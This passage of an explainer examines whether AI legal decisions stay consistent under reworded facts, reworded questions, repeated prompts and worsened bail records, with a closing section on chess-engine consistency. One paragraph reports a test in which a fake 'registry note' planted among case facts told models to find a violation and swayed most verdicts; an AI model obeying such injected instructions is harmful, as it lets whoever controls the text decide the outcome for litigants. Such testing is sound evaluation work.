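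The closest tests of symmetry come from other games. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes rotated, reflected and colour-inverted boards as controls in a set of Go problems for language models. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by trial and error on a game with 5,478 positions, the same number as noughts and crosses. The model had not learned to use the symmetry. When a board was rotated or reflected, the model's move often did not change to match. These failures were no more common when no version of the board had appeared in training, so unfamiliar boards were not the cause in this case.

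## Does rewording the facts change a model's legal decision?

Rewording a case can change a language model's verdict, but how often depends heavily on which fact is reworded. In a 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues using cases from the European Court of Human Rights, rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the verdict, but rewording the fact that most influenced the model reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

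Unlike the chess engines, this small, older model had no proven superhuman skill. Even much larger models fall short of legal experts on some tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet failed the written part of the exam for Poland's public-procurement adjudicators.

### The human-rights classifier

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case in the dataset is a list of facts in ordinary prose, and the model has to predict whether there was a violation.

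The researchers built their model on LEGAL-BERT, a language model trained on legal text. LEGAL-BERT turns a passage into a list of numbers and does not write replies. It encoded each fact separately, and the researchers trained two more layers to combine these encodings into one probability of a violation. The verdict is "violation" if that probability is above 50%.

The classifier was right on 81.6% of the test cases. It caught 93.3% of the violations, and 81.4% of its "violation" verdicts were correct. These three figures are enough to work out how far it leaned towards finding violations. Let $v$ be the share of cases with a violation. The classifier missed $0.067v$ of all cases and raised false alarms in about $0.213v$, and together these make up its 18.4% of errors:

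$$0.067v + 0.213v = 0.184 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \approx 0.66.$$

A program that always answered "violation" would therefore have scored about 66%. By the same calculation, the classifier found a violation in about 41% of the cases that had none, and it answered "no violation" only about a quarter of the time.

### Rewording one fact at a time

The researchers took 500 test cases and reworded one fact at a time. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write three versions of each chosen fact, with instructions to keep exactly the same information and formal style. They then checked by hand that the meaning had not changed.

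One of the facts describes how two applicants earned their money. The table shows three phrases from it and two of the rewordings.

| Original | First rewording | Third rewording |
|---|---|---|
| "the first applicant is unemployed" | "the primary petitioner is without a job" | "the initial petitioner is unemployed" |
| "inherited shares of several plots of land" | "received inherited shares of numerous land plots" | "inherited portions of a few different plots of land" |
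| "a second-hand car" | "a used automobile" | "a used car" |

The study uses this fact to illustrate the method and doesn't say whether it changed a verdict.

In the first experiment, the researchers picked ten facts at random from each case and tested three versions of each, for 30 tests per case and 15,000 in all. They skipped very short facts, which are hard to reword, and the opening fact, which is nearly the same in every case. The classifier was very consistent, and verdicts flipped only where the original probability was close to 50%. A shift from 51% to 49% reverses the verdict but barely changes the estimate, so these flips are mild failures, comparable to the small gaps between a chess engine's evaluations of equivalent boards.

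### The fact with the most attention

In the second experiment, the researchers used the classifier's inner workings to choose the fact. The layer that combines the facts is an attention layer, which gives each fact a weight. In simplified form, if $h_i$ stands for the numbers that encode fact $i$ and $a_i$ for its weight, the layer summarises the case as

$$c = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

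and the last layer turns $c$ into a probability. Suppose a rewording changes the encoding of one fact by $\Delta$ and leaves the weights about the same. The summary then changes by $a_i\Delta$. If the fact has a weight of 0.4, this is twenty times the change that the same $\Delta$ would cause in a fact with a weight of 0.02. The real layer is more complicated, because rewording a fact can also change the weights, but a heavily weighted fact generally has more influence.

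For each case, the researchers found the fact with the largest weight and tested three rewordings of it. The rewordings reversed the verdict in 50% of the cases where the classifier had predicted no violation and 7% of the cases where it had predicted one.

If the 500 cases had the same mix as the whole test set, about 124 of them started as "no violation" and 376 as "violation". That gives about 62 flips from "no violation" to "violation" and 26 the other way, or 18% of all cases. A single rewording may change fewer verdicts than this. If the researchers counted a case as flipped when any one of its three rewordings changed the verdict, the rate for one rewording of a "no violation" case could be as low as 17%.

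Fluri and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a strong bias towards predicting violations, which fits the classifier's many false alarms. Such a bias could produce the flips in more than one way. The "no violation" probabilities may have started closer to 50%, so that a smaller change was enough to reverse the prediction. Or the rewordings may have been less like the Court's own prose, and the classifier may have defaulted to its more common answer on unfamiliar text. Comparing cases that start equally far from 50% on either side would help to distinguish these explanations.

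The training data may also have made the "no violation" verdicts fragile. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, examined a 2019 dataset that is probably the one Fluri and colleagues used. Its training set labels 3,549 cases as non-violations, but only 652 were correctly labelled. Another 2,612 were inadmissible, so the Court never decided whether there had been a violation. In others, the Court did find a violation but a keyword search missed it. A classifier trained on these labels may have learned mainly to recognise inadmissible complaints.

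These errors cast doubt on the 81.6% accuracy figure but don't affect the flip rates, because the consistency check compares two outputs of the same classifier without using the labels.

A large attention weight doesn't mean that a lawyer would consider the fact important. Namazov and colleagues tested two methods for extracting the passages behind a similar classifier's predictions. One of the methods can use attention weights. The extracted passages differed substantially from those that legal experts chose. Some of the flips may therefore come from rewording a fact that would matter little to a court.

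### Did the rewording change the law?

A change in wording that looks harmless to a layperson can alter a legal case. The third rewording in the table may do this by replacing a "share" of a plot with a "portion". A person who inherits a share normally owns the plot together with others, while a portion could be a separate piece of ground. The rewording also moves the land from a village to a town. In a property dispute, the first change could matter, and a court would be entitled to reach a different verdict.

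Poor paraphrasing alone is unlikely to explain the main result, though. GPT-3.5-turbo also reworded the random facts, and those rewordings hardly ever changed the verdict. A paraphrasing error may matter more in a heavily weighted fact, but errors in legal meaning should weaken the applicant's case about as often as they strengthen it. Instead, most of the verdicts that changed moved towards finding a violation.

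This argument applies to the overall pattern, so it can't establish that the two wordings in any single pair are legally equivalent. To check a pair, a lawyer could read both versions of the fact without seeing the verdicts and discard the pair if the difference might matter in law. Only pairs whose verdicts flipped would need checking, which would take much less work than checking every rewording.

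### Rewording the question

Testers can also avoid the problem by rewording the question and leaving the facts unchanged. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this with human-rights cases in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They tested five open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and reasoned step by step about whether a state had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life.

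Changing only the phrasing of the question reversed between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Each model decided about 30 cases, so four to seven verdicts changed per model. With so few cases, an observed rate of 23.3% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 41%.

For comparison, the researchers kept the facts the same but asked about Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. This changed 31.0% to 58.6% of the verdicts. Rewording the question should not have changed any verdicts, but many of these changes may have been correct because a state can violate one article without violating the other.

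Hiding an instruction among the facts swayed the models much more easily than rewording the facts did. When Sadhu and colleagues added a fake "registry note" telling the model to find a violation, 73.3% to 96.4% of the verdicts were findings of violation. Some of these verdicts would have been the same without the note.

Other studies have used questions about the meaning of contracts. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions and found that various models' answers depended considerably on the phrasing. With that many rewordings, the effect can be measured precisely for each question, but five questions are too few to show how common the problem is across the law.

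In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 138 questions in nine ways each. The questions are based on real insurance contracts. In one, a driver's policy covers damage to car accessories, and the model has to say whether that includes a GPS device that was in the car during an accident. Some variants swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes" or reversed the order of two answer options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, which sometimes contained a "not".

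The researchers tested 15 models, for a total of 2,070 model-question pairs. The model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of those pairs. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would have produced about eight unanimous results, since nine tosses all land the same way about once in 256 attempts.

GPT-4 was much more consistent than a coin flip would be. It gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on only five of the 138 questions, but under eight of the nine on another 63 and under seven on another 57. Some of the wordings are also hard for people, such as asking whether one disagrees that the driver is not covered. The four most troublesome wordings produced two-thirds of the minority verdicts, but even without them, the verdicts were unanimous only 33% of the time.

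Part of the inconsistency came from a fixed preference for one answer. Under the plainest wording, three of the 15 models gave the same verdict on every question. Like the engine that calls every position a draw, a model that always says "yes" would pass any test that only rephrases the question without reversing its meaning. Adding a "not" exposes such a model, because "yes" then means the opposite. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the question from "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 46 percentage points.

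Apart from GPT-4, Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little or no training beyond learning from text and following instructions. They had all the models answer without step-by-step reasoning. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

The format of a question can still affect a newer model's answer. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) changed how multiple-choice questions on law and medicine were presented. In some versions they replaced the option labels with Roman numerals, removed the labels, or always put the right answer last. The content stayed the same, so a model's choice should have too. The tested models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, were sensitive to these superficial cues in the legal questions.

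### Asking exactly the same question twenty times

Language models that write their answers can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. A tester who ignores this may blame the wording for a difference that would have appeared anyway.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured this variation on 500 difficult questions drawn from US federal courts of appeals decisions in which three judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. The models then had to say which party should win.

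The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times, in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 verdicts differed from the rest.

| Model | Questions with both verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% |
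| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 | 50.4% |

They also gave 50 of the questions to o1, which reasons at length before answering and doesn't allow a temperature of zero. It was unstable on 14 of them (28%). All four models are now well behind the leading ones.

The causes are uncertain because the companies keep the details of their systems secret. The researchers mainly suspect tiny rounding differences, which arise when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order or when different servers handle the same request. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the argument can then develop differently.

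The percentages in the table are not the chance that two users will receive opposite verdicts. If a model gives its less common verdict with probability $r$, two independent users disagree with probability

$$2r(1-r).$$

The chance of disagreement is 42% for a question that splits 14 to 6, where $r$ is about 0.3, and 9.5% for one that splits 19 to 1. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had splits close to 19 to 1. Some instability can also go undetected in 20 attempts. If the true value of $r$ is 0.05, all 20 verdicts will agree about 36% of the time.

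To separate the effect of wording from this background variation, a tester can repeat one wording as many times as there are rewordings. Fluri and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-turbo on forecasting questions. Its probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points for 30.8% of the questions across four different wordings. The figure was only 6% across four identical copies, so most of the disagreement in this test came from the wording.

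The human-rights classifier needs no such control, because a classifier of this kind gives essentially the same probability whenever it receives the same text.

### What if both verdicts are defensible?

A hard case may have no single right answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question. The expert found none of the analyses unsound; the answers weighed the arguments differently. The outcome of one commercial speech case depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each model sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't. *Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly argues that when a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of a model's conflicting answers may be viable.

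The proof behind consistency checks assumes that each question has a correct answer. If the law permits either verdict, a model can give both without either being wrong, which weakens the proof.

But the objection doesn't apply to every legal question. If the human-rights classifier's task is to predict what the Court found, and the Court ruled on the complaint, one of two opposite predictions must be wrong. Some questions of interpretation also have answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) uses contracts, where lawyers broadly agree that the aim of interpretation is to find the term the parties would have written. The study compares interpretations with the term the parties actually wrote, and reports that readers can recover that term from the surrounding text.

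The closeness of the cases also doesn't fully explain the flips. If it did, the three models should have been unstable on largely the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, compared with about 11.5 if their instability had been unrelated, but most of the instability was particular to one model. Claude often gave 20 identical verdicts on a question where GPT-4o's verdicts varied.

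Even when both verdicts are defensible, a model that switches between them because the facts were reworded is deciding in a faulty way. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a difficult child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. His method was wrong whichever parent the coin picked, because a coin toss has no bearing on who has the stronger claim, and neither does writing "automobile" instead of "car". One person could win and another lose on the same facts for no legal reason, and a party who controls the wording can keep trying versions until one wins. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping".

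A model could handle such cases better by reporting how close they are. Suppose it gives one party a 52% chance of winning under one wording and 48% under another. The verdict flips, but the two estimates nearly agree, and both show that the case could go either way. For hard cases, comparing these estimates is a fairer check than comparing verdicts. The human-rights classifier's flips near 50% would then not count as failures, but a large swing in probability still would.

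Making a model give the same verdict every time would not solve the problem, because it could hide a real disagreement about the law. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, warn about models that settle on one meaning of a term when several are legitimate. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that grade answers rather than decide cases. Three examiners and 26 models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models were at or near the majority's reading. A user who consulted only the models would have had little sign that a trained examiner read the rules differently.

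## Can a worse criminal record win a defendant bail?

A worse criminal record did win defendants bail from GPT-3.5-turbo, but rarely. Fluri and colleagues asked the model to decide bail for 1,560 real defendants, then asked again after making each record slightly better or slightly worse. For ten defendants, the model granted bail on the more serious record and denied it on the milder one. For another 68, the more serious record also got the more favorable answer, but one of the two answers was "undecided".

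This is an ordering check, so a worse record may change the decision only from granting bail to denying it. GPT-3.5-turbo has no proven skill at deciding bail, so its failures are not evidence about a superhuman system.

### How the test worked

The defendants come from data that the news organisation ProPublica collected to investigate COMPAS, a system that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The prompt listed each defendant's sex, age and charge, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of prior convictions, juvenile felony charges and juvenile misdemeanour charges. The researchers asked the model to act as an expert assistant to a judge, weigh the relevant factors, and then answer YES or NO.

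They then wrote five milder and five more serious versions of each record. For each version they randomly picked one or two of four features (the charge, the prior crimes and the two kinds of juvenile charge) and made them slightly better or worse. Sex and age stayed the same.

The model sometimes said that it was undecided or left the decision to the judge, although the instructions required YES or NO. The researchers treated this as a third answer between the other two. If NO counts as 0, UNDECIDED as 1 and YES as 2, and $r'$ is a more serious version of the record $r$, then the model's answers $f$ should satisfy

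$$f(r') \le f(r).$$

Fluri and colleagues illustrate a case in which the model denied bail but would have approved it if the suspect had committed one more crime. Suppose a hypothetical 30-year-old man faces a felony theft charge and has two prior convictions, and the model answers NO to bail. The researchers then change "two" to "three", leave the rest of the prompt alone, and the model answers YES. At least one answer is wrong, because an extra conviction should not turn a denial into an approval.

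### Seventy-eight defendants or ten?

| Temperature | Inconsistent defendants | Bail on the original record, denied on a milder one | Denied on the original record, bail on a worse one | Involving UNDECIDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 (5.0%) | 7 | 3 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 21 (1.35%) | 1 | 1 | 19 |

The paper's main text describes all 78 cases as denials of bail that changed when the record got worse. The appendix shows that most were not reversals. Only 0.6% of defendants got YES on one record and NO on a milder one, and 0.1% at the higher temperature.

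The cases involving UNDECIDED are still failures of a kind, because a worse record can still help the defendant. UNDECIDED leaves the decision to a human judge, who may grant release, while NO is a recommendation against it. These cases are weaker evidence, though, because the model was not supposed to answer UNDECIDED, and it may have done so because of the course its reasoning happened to take rather than because the worse record made its assessment more favorable to bail.

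The count of ten could also miss a few reversals. Suppose the model outputs UNDECIDED for the original record, NO for a milder version and YES for a worse one. Neither comparison with the original would count as a reversal, because each involves an UNDECIDED, but the answers for the two altered versions contradict each other.

Each defendant gave the model several chances to fail. If it denied bail on the original record, any of the five worse versions could expose a contradiction. If it granted bail, any of the five milder ones could. With five independent chances, a failure rate of about 1% per comparison is enough to make 5% of defendants inconsistent:

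$$1-(1-0.01)^5 \approx 0.049.$$

The equivalent rate for outright reversals is about one comparison in 780. Some of these failures may come from random variation between answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured this variation for forecasting but report no such control for bail.

The model was more consistent at a temperature of 0.5 than at 0, which is odd because a higher temperature makes its choice of words more random. Fluri and colleagues don't explain this. In the forecasting tests, they asked each question several times and took the median answer. If they did the same for bail, taking the median may have removed stray answers at 0.5, while at 0 the model would usually have repeated a stray answer every time.

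The researchers think the model did better on bail than on forecasting because the bail prompt contains so few facts. With so few, a model can apply a simple rule, such as giving two points for a felony charge and one for each prior conviction, and denying bail at four points or more. Under this rule, a worse record can only add points, so it can never turn a denial into a release. The rule would pass every ordering check even if four points were a bad threshold.

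*From Arraignment to Resolution*, a 2026 paper on predicting court cases, cites a 2018 finding by Dressel and Farid that a formula with only two features matches the overall accuracy of the commercial system COMPAS, which is roughly 65%. People with little or no criminal-justice expertise were about as accurate.

### Could a worse record ever justify release?

The test assumes that making a record worse never strengthens the case for bail. Earlier studies had used nearly the same prompt to ask people and language models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead because they think it possible, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes, one more lowers the true chance of reoffending. If so, a model that predicted a lower risk for the worse record could be right.

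The researchers argue that releasing the defendant with the worse record is unfair and illogical regardless of the statistics. A bail decision determines how someone is treated, whereas a forecast only describes them. If courts released people because an extra conviction had lowered their estimated risk, some defendants would be better off for having committed another crime. The researchers also tested the original question about reoffending and found similar inconsistencies, but those are errors only if the true risk always rises as the record gets worse.

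A judge could reasonably release a man with six convictions if he had attended every one of his hearings, since courts deciding bail usually want to know whether the defendant will return for trial. But the prompt included no information about past attendance, and a larger number of convictions alone is not a reason to expect it.

The objection is stronger for changes to the charge. A felony is legally more serious than a misdemeanour, but a defendant charged with a felony is not always more dangerous to release. A judge might worry more about releasing a man charged with misdemeanour assault on his partner than one charged with felony fraud. Replacing the first charge with the second would make the record look worse by category but strengthen the case for release. The published counts do not separate changes to the charge from changes to the number of past crimes, so some of the 78 cases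 may be defensible. This defence is much weaker when the change is an added conviction.

### The same idea on simpler classifiers

A year earlier, *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) reported ordering checks on two small classifiers trained on the COMPAS data. One was a neural network with three small hidden layers, and the other was a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. Both rated each person's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. The network was right 74% of the time and the tree 72%.

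The researchers wrote twelve rules in six pairs. For example, the predicted risk should not fall when a person's number of felonies increases, or rise when that number decreases. A program took real people's records from the test data, changed one feature and compared the predictions before and after the change. It ran 5,000 tests of each rule, and the researchers repeated the process ten times. The table shows the average number of distinct failures in 5,000 tests.

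| Feature changed | Network, made worse | Network, made better | Tree, made worse | Tree, made better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior crimes | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Has reoffended | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has reoffended violently | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The network broke seven of the twelve rules and the tree broke six. The network did worst on added misdemeanours, which lowered its predicted risk in at least 12% of tests. Both classifiers passed the "has reoffended" tests only because that feature almost never affected their predictions.

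The two rules in each pair are logically the same. If adding three misdemeanours to a record lowers the predicted risk, then removing three from the resulting record raises it. The counts differ so much because the tests start from real people. Most of them probably have few misdemeanours, so there is little to remove, while adding several creates a record unlike any in the training data. In the felony test, the program added one to ten felonies at a time. A network trained on almost nobody with eight felonies has to extrapolate, and nothing in its design forces the predicted risk to rise with the number of felonies.

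These results suggest that a short list of features is not enough to keep failures rare. The classifiers also worked from a simple table of features, but they failed some rules far more often than GPT-3.5-turbo failed the bail test. The smaller changes in the bail test probably helped GPT-3.5-turbo. Its training data also included a lot of text in which more crime is worse, while the small classifiers had to learn this from the COMPAS records alone.

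The caveat about reoffending also applies here. The classifiers were predicting risk, and Christakis and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly accurate model could break one of their rules. Still, it is hard to believe that extra misdemeanours lower a defendant's risk in 12% of cases.

*Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) describes a tool that speeds up such checks by skipping any question whose answer can't affect the result. In the bail test, if a defendant gets YES on the original record, none of the five worse versions can reveal a failure, because no answer is more lenient than YES. A tester could skip those five and ask six questions instead of eleven. On a range of models, including the COMPAS classifiers, the tool still found the same failures and was typically 33% faster.

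### Newer models and facts that should not matter

The bail result comes from one old model, GPT-3.5-turbo, although Fluri and colleagues also list GPT-4 when they introduce their legal tests. Later work with newer models has examined a related question, whether legally irrelevant facts change a decision.

The largest of these experiments concerns criminal sentencing in China. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) altered 1,100 court documents one fact at a time to produce 177,100 versions. They varied 65 features, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Legal experts removed combinations in which the feature could matter in law, such as the defendant's occupation when the charge is accepting bribes. Sixteen language models then sentenced the defendants.

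The researchers measured both inconsistency and bias. A model is inconsistent if the sentence it gives changes when an irrelevant fact changes, and biased if those changes tend to go in one direction. To measure bias, they compared versions of the same case and estimated the effect of each feature on the logarithm of the sentence. An effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

Across the sixteen models, greater inconsistency went with less bias. This is possible because a model could give women two extra months in half the cases and two fewer in the other half, which would make it highly inconsistent but leave almost no bias on average. A model that gave women one extra month in every case would be biased by the same amount each time.

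Hu, Xue and colleagues found both problems in all the models, and the biases were strongest for demographic features. Neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on its fairness. Models whose sentences were closer to those of real courts were more biased, perhaps because real sentences contain some of the same biases. These tests altered facts that should have no effect, so they don't show whether newer models would still grant bail on a worse record.

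Other researchers have found models that were very hard to sway. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models decisions with explicit rules in healthcare, finance and education. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the minimum is 680, so the correct answer is to refuse. The researchers added either a vivid story about the applicant's hardship or a passage of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden. Neither changes the credit score, so the answer should stay the same.

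The stories made almost no difference. Chun and Elkins measured the effect with Cohen's $h$, which compares two approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

The researchers found an $h$ of 0.003, which is a difference of about 0.15 percentage points for approval rates near 50%. When they changed a fact that mattered, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly 82.2% of the time, so the models were not just giving fixed answers. They still got nearly a fifth of these simple cases wrong.

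Bail differs from the mortgage case in that no law sets a number of convictions above which a judge must refuse it. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used a looser task of this kind, in which language models played jurors with various backgrounds and judged how severely to treat a defendant. Expressions of remorse made a sizable minority of the models more lenient, and emotional appeals did the same for a modest majority. One juror played by GPT-5-mini trusted the defendant "as a father and small-business owner", but a shared occupation is not a legitimate reason for leniency, as remorse can be.

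Ordering checks also can't catch a model that denies bail to everyone. Catching it requires pairs of cases with different right answers. *PROSE* (2026), which deals with models' bias towards guilty verdicts, builds such pairs. It takes a case in which the facts establish guilt and changes one element of the offence to make the defendant innocent, without introducing an outside excuse such as self-defence. The other facts stay as close to the original as possible. A model that always convicts gets exactly one case in each pair wrong.

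### Are human judges more consistent?

Experimenters can't give human judges quite the same test, because a judge who has just refused bail to a man with two convictions will remember the case when it comes back with three. They therefore usually give different versions of a case to different people, and the results mix each person's own inconsistency with disagreement between people. There is no human figure to compare with the 5% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

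Chun and Elkins cite a review of 48 studies, which found that inadmissible evidence affected jurors' decisions even when they were told to disregard it. The effect had an $h$ of roughly 0.30 to 0.45, or about 15 to 22 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. They describe the effect on their models as about a hundred times smaller than such human effects. The comparison is not quite fair to the jurors, because inadmissible evidence, such as an illegally obtained confession, may be good evidence of guilt, and that makes it harder to ignore than a sad story that has no bearing on a credit score.

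Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, offer a closer comparison. They gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war-crimes trial, a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic portrait of the defendant with a lower-court decision that followed precedent or departed from it. On a strict view of the law, precedent should affect the outcome but sympathy for the defendant should not.

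Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent had little effect. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, with little success. The evidence is thin because it concerns one model and one unusual case, and only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the case's four versions.

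Studies of real courts cover far more cases but can't hold the facts fixed. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but doesn't specify how to weigh them. Zambrano trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and another on rulings by many judges. The single-judge models predicted rulings better, even though the pooled model had 20 to 100 times as much data. If judges were interchangeable, the pooled model should have done at least as well. The best single-judge model reached 92.85% on F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, compared with 82.63% for the pooled model.

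Zambrano takes this as evidence that the outcome depends partly on the judge. It probably does, but judges in different places also see different families. Courts placed the child with the father in 29.6% of rulings in Agen and 16.3% in Paris. A model trained on one judge's rulings may therefore learn the local mix of cases as well as that judge's habits. The best of many single-judge models will also perform well partly by luck.

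### Did consistency make the decisions better?

Posner and Saran report that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but they don't conclude that it was the better judge. They note that its decisions closely matched those of students, whom few people would consider qualified for the bench. If a judge's job is only to apply the rules, GPT-4o was right to ignore sympathy for a defendant, because it leads to errors. But if the job includes softening a rule that would produce an unjust result, the judges may have been using judgment that the students had yet to acquire. The experiment can't show which view is right, because people on both sides can accept its results.

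Bail allows a more practical test, because researchers can count how many released defendants miss their court dates or are arrested again. *From Arraignment to Resolution* reports that researchers in 2018 trained a statistical model on 758,027 pretrial cases from New York City. They found that its predictions could in principle reduce both crime and the jail population, compared with the judges' decisions. This is the strongest evidence here that a machine could improve on judges, but the model was trained on local outcomes, unlike a language model answering from general knowledge. The gain may come as much from predicting risk better as from treating similar defendants alike.

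A consistent model can also be wrong about a whole population. A 2023 study found that models simple enough to fit on one page could match more complicated ones on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. It also found that models of reoffending transfer poorly between jurisdictions and need retraining on local cases. A points table built in one state and used in the other could pass every ordering check and still lead courts to detain many people who would have returned for trial.

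## Does a contradiction expose a real error, and does agreement rule one out?

A contradiction always exposes an error, and the size of the contradiction sets a minimum for the size of the error. Agreement rules out very little, because a system can make the same mistake on every version of a question. Chess endgames and forecasts are good for studying both points, because perfect play is known for some endgames and the outcomes of forecasts eventually become known.

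### How large must the error be?

Suppose two equivalent inputs share the correct answer $t$, and a system answers $a$ to one and $b$ to the other, a distance $d$ apart. The distance between the answers can't be greater than the sum of their distances from the correct answer:

$$d = |a-b| \le |a-t| + |b-t|.$$

If two answers should be equal but differ by $d$, at least one is off by $d/2$ or more, because two smaller errors would add up to less than $d$. For example, when Leela's winning chances for two equivalent boards differ by 69 percentage points, at least one is off by 34.5 points or more.

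Under perfect play, the player to move in a chess position either wins or doesn't, so the correct winning chance is 100% or 0%. Suppose two estimates for the same position are 20% and 89%. The first is 80 points too low if the position is won, and the second is 89 points too high if it isn't. Whenever two estimates are 69 points apart, at least one must be off by 69 points or more. They can't both be off by only 34.5 points, because the correct chance would then have to be halfway between them.

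This stricter bound is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. Two matching estimates of 50% would each be 50 points off by the same standard, and nobody would call them faulty. The engine can't search to the end of the game, so its winning chance reflects what it could work out with limited computation. In the same way, a person who hasn't calculated the thousandth digit of pi can reasonably give a 50% chance that it is even.

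Squared error gives a measure of the harm that also works for estimates of this kind. If $m$ is the average of the two answers, then

$$\frac{(a-t)^2+(b-t)^2}{2} = (m-t)^2 + \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2.$$

Replacing both answers with their average removes the last term, whatever the truth is. For a gap of 69 points, this reduces the mean squared error by about 0.12. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, so the contradiction alone adds nearly half that much error. Limited computation doesn't excuse this error, because anyone who knows that the boards are equivalent can avoid it without knowing who is winning.

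The bound doesn't show which answer is worse or whether the engine chose a bad move. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compares Leela's moves with endgame tablebases, and two of its examples show that evaluation errors and move errors are only loosely connected. In one, each side has a king and a queen. Moving the queen to g1 wins, and moving it to a1 only draws. Leela's network evaluates the resulting positions at 0.35 and 0.01, when the correct values are 1 and 0. Its value for the winning move is far too low but still higher than its value for the drawing move, and a short search finds the win.

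In the other example, White has a king and a pawn against a king and a rook. Two king moves win, and the network evaluates them at 0.85 and 0.39. A third king move only draws, but the network gives it 0.91. The 0.85 is fairly accurate, but Leela ranks the drawing move higher until its search reaches about 12,000 simulations.

### Why can't an engine avoid every contradiction?

An engine would have to solve chess to avoid some contradictions. Suppose an engine recognises a finished game, and its evaluation never changes, apart from the sign, after it plays its recommended move. Each evaluation must then match the next until the game ends, so every evaluation exactly predicts the result of the engine playing itself from that position. An engine that searches a few hundred nodes generally can't predict its own moves to the end of a game.

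Even this engine could be wrong, because it might predict a loss that it causes with its own bad move. To rule that out, it must also recommend the move with the best evaluation in every position. Its evaluations would then be correct in all positions one move from the end, because it recognises every result it can reach. The same reasoning applies to positions two moves from the end, then three, and so on back to the opening. An engine that is completely consistent in this way therefore plays perfectly, so any engine that doesn't play perfectly must contradict itself somewhere.

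Programs of Leela's type do not play perfectly. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, point out that when such programs play themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. The starting position has only one correct result, so with perfect play either the same side would win every time or every game would be a draw. Comparing the results of self-play games is therefore a consistency check applied to whole games.

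A single large revision after a recommended move doesn't prove that an engine reasoned badly. If an engine gives many positions a 68% chance of winning and wins about 68% of them, those estimates are well calibrated, even though a deeper look will sometimes reduce one to zero. Leela's drop from 68% to 0% after its move Re8 could be such a case, although the first estimate was still wrong about that position. To show that the engine is systematically overconfident, a tester would need many such estimates and the results of the games.

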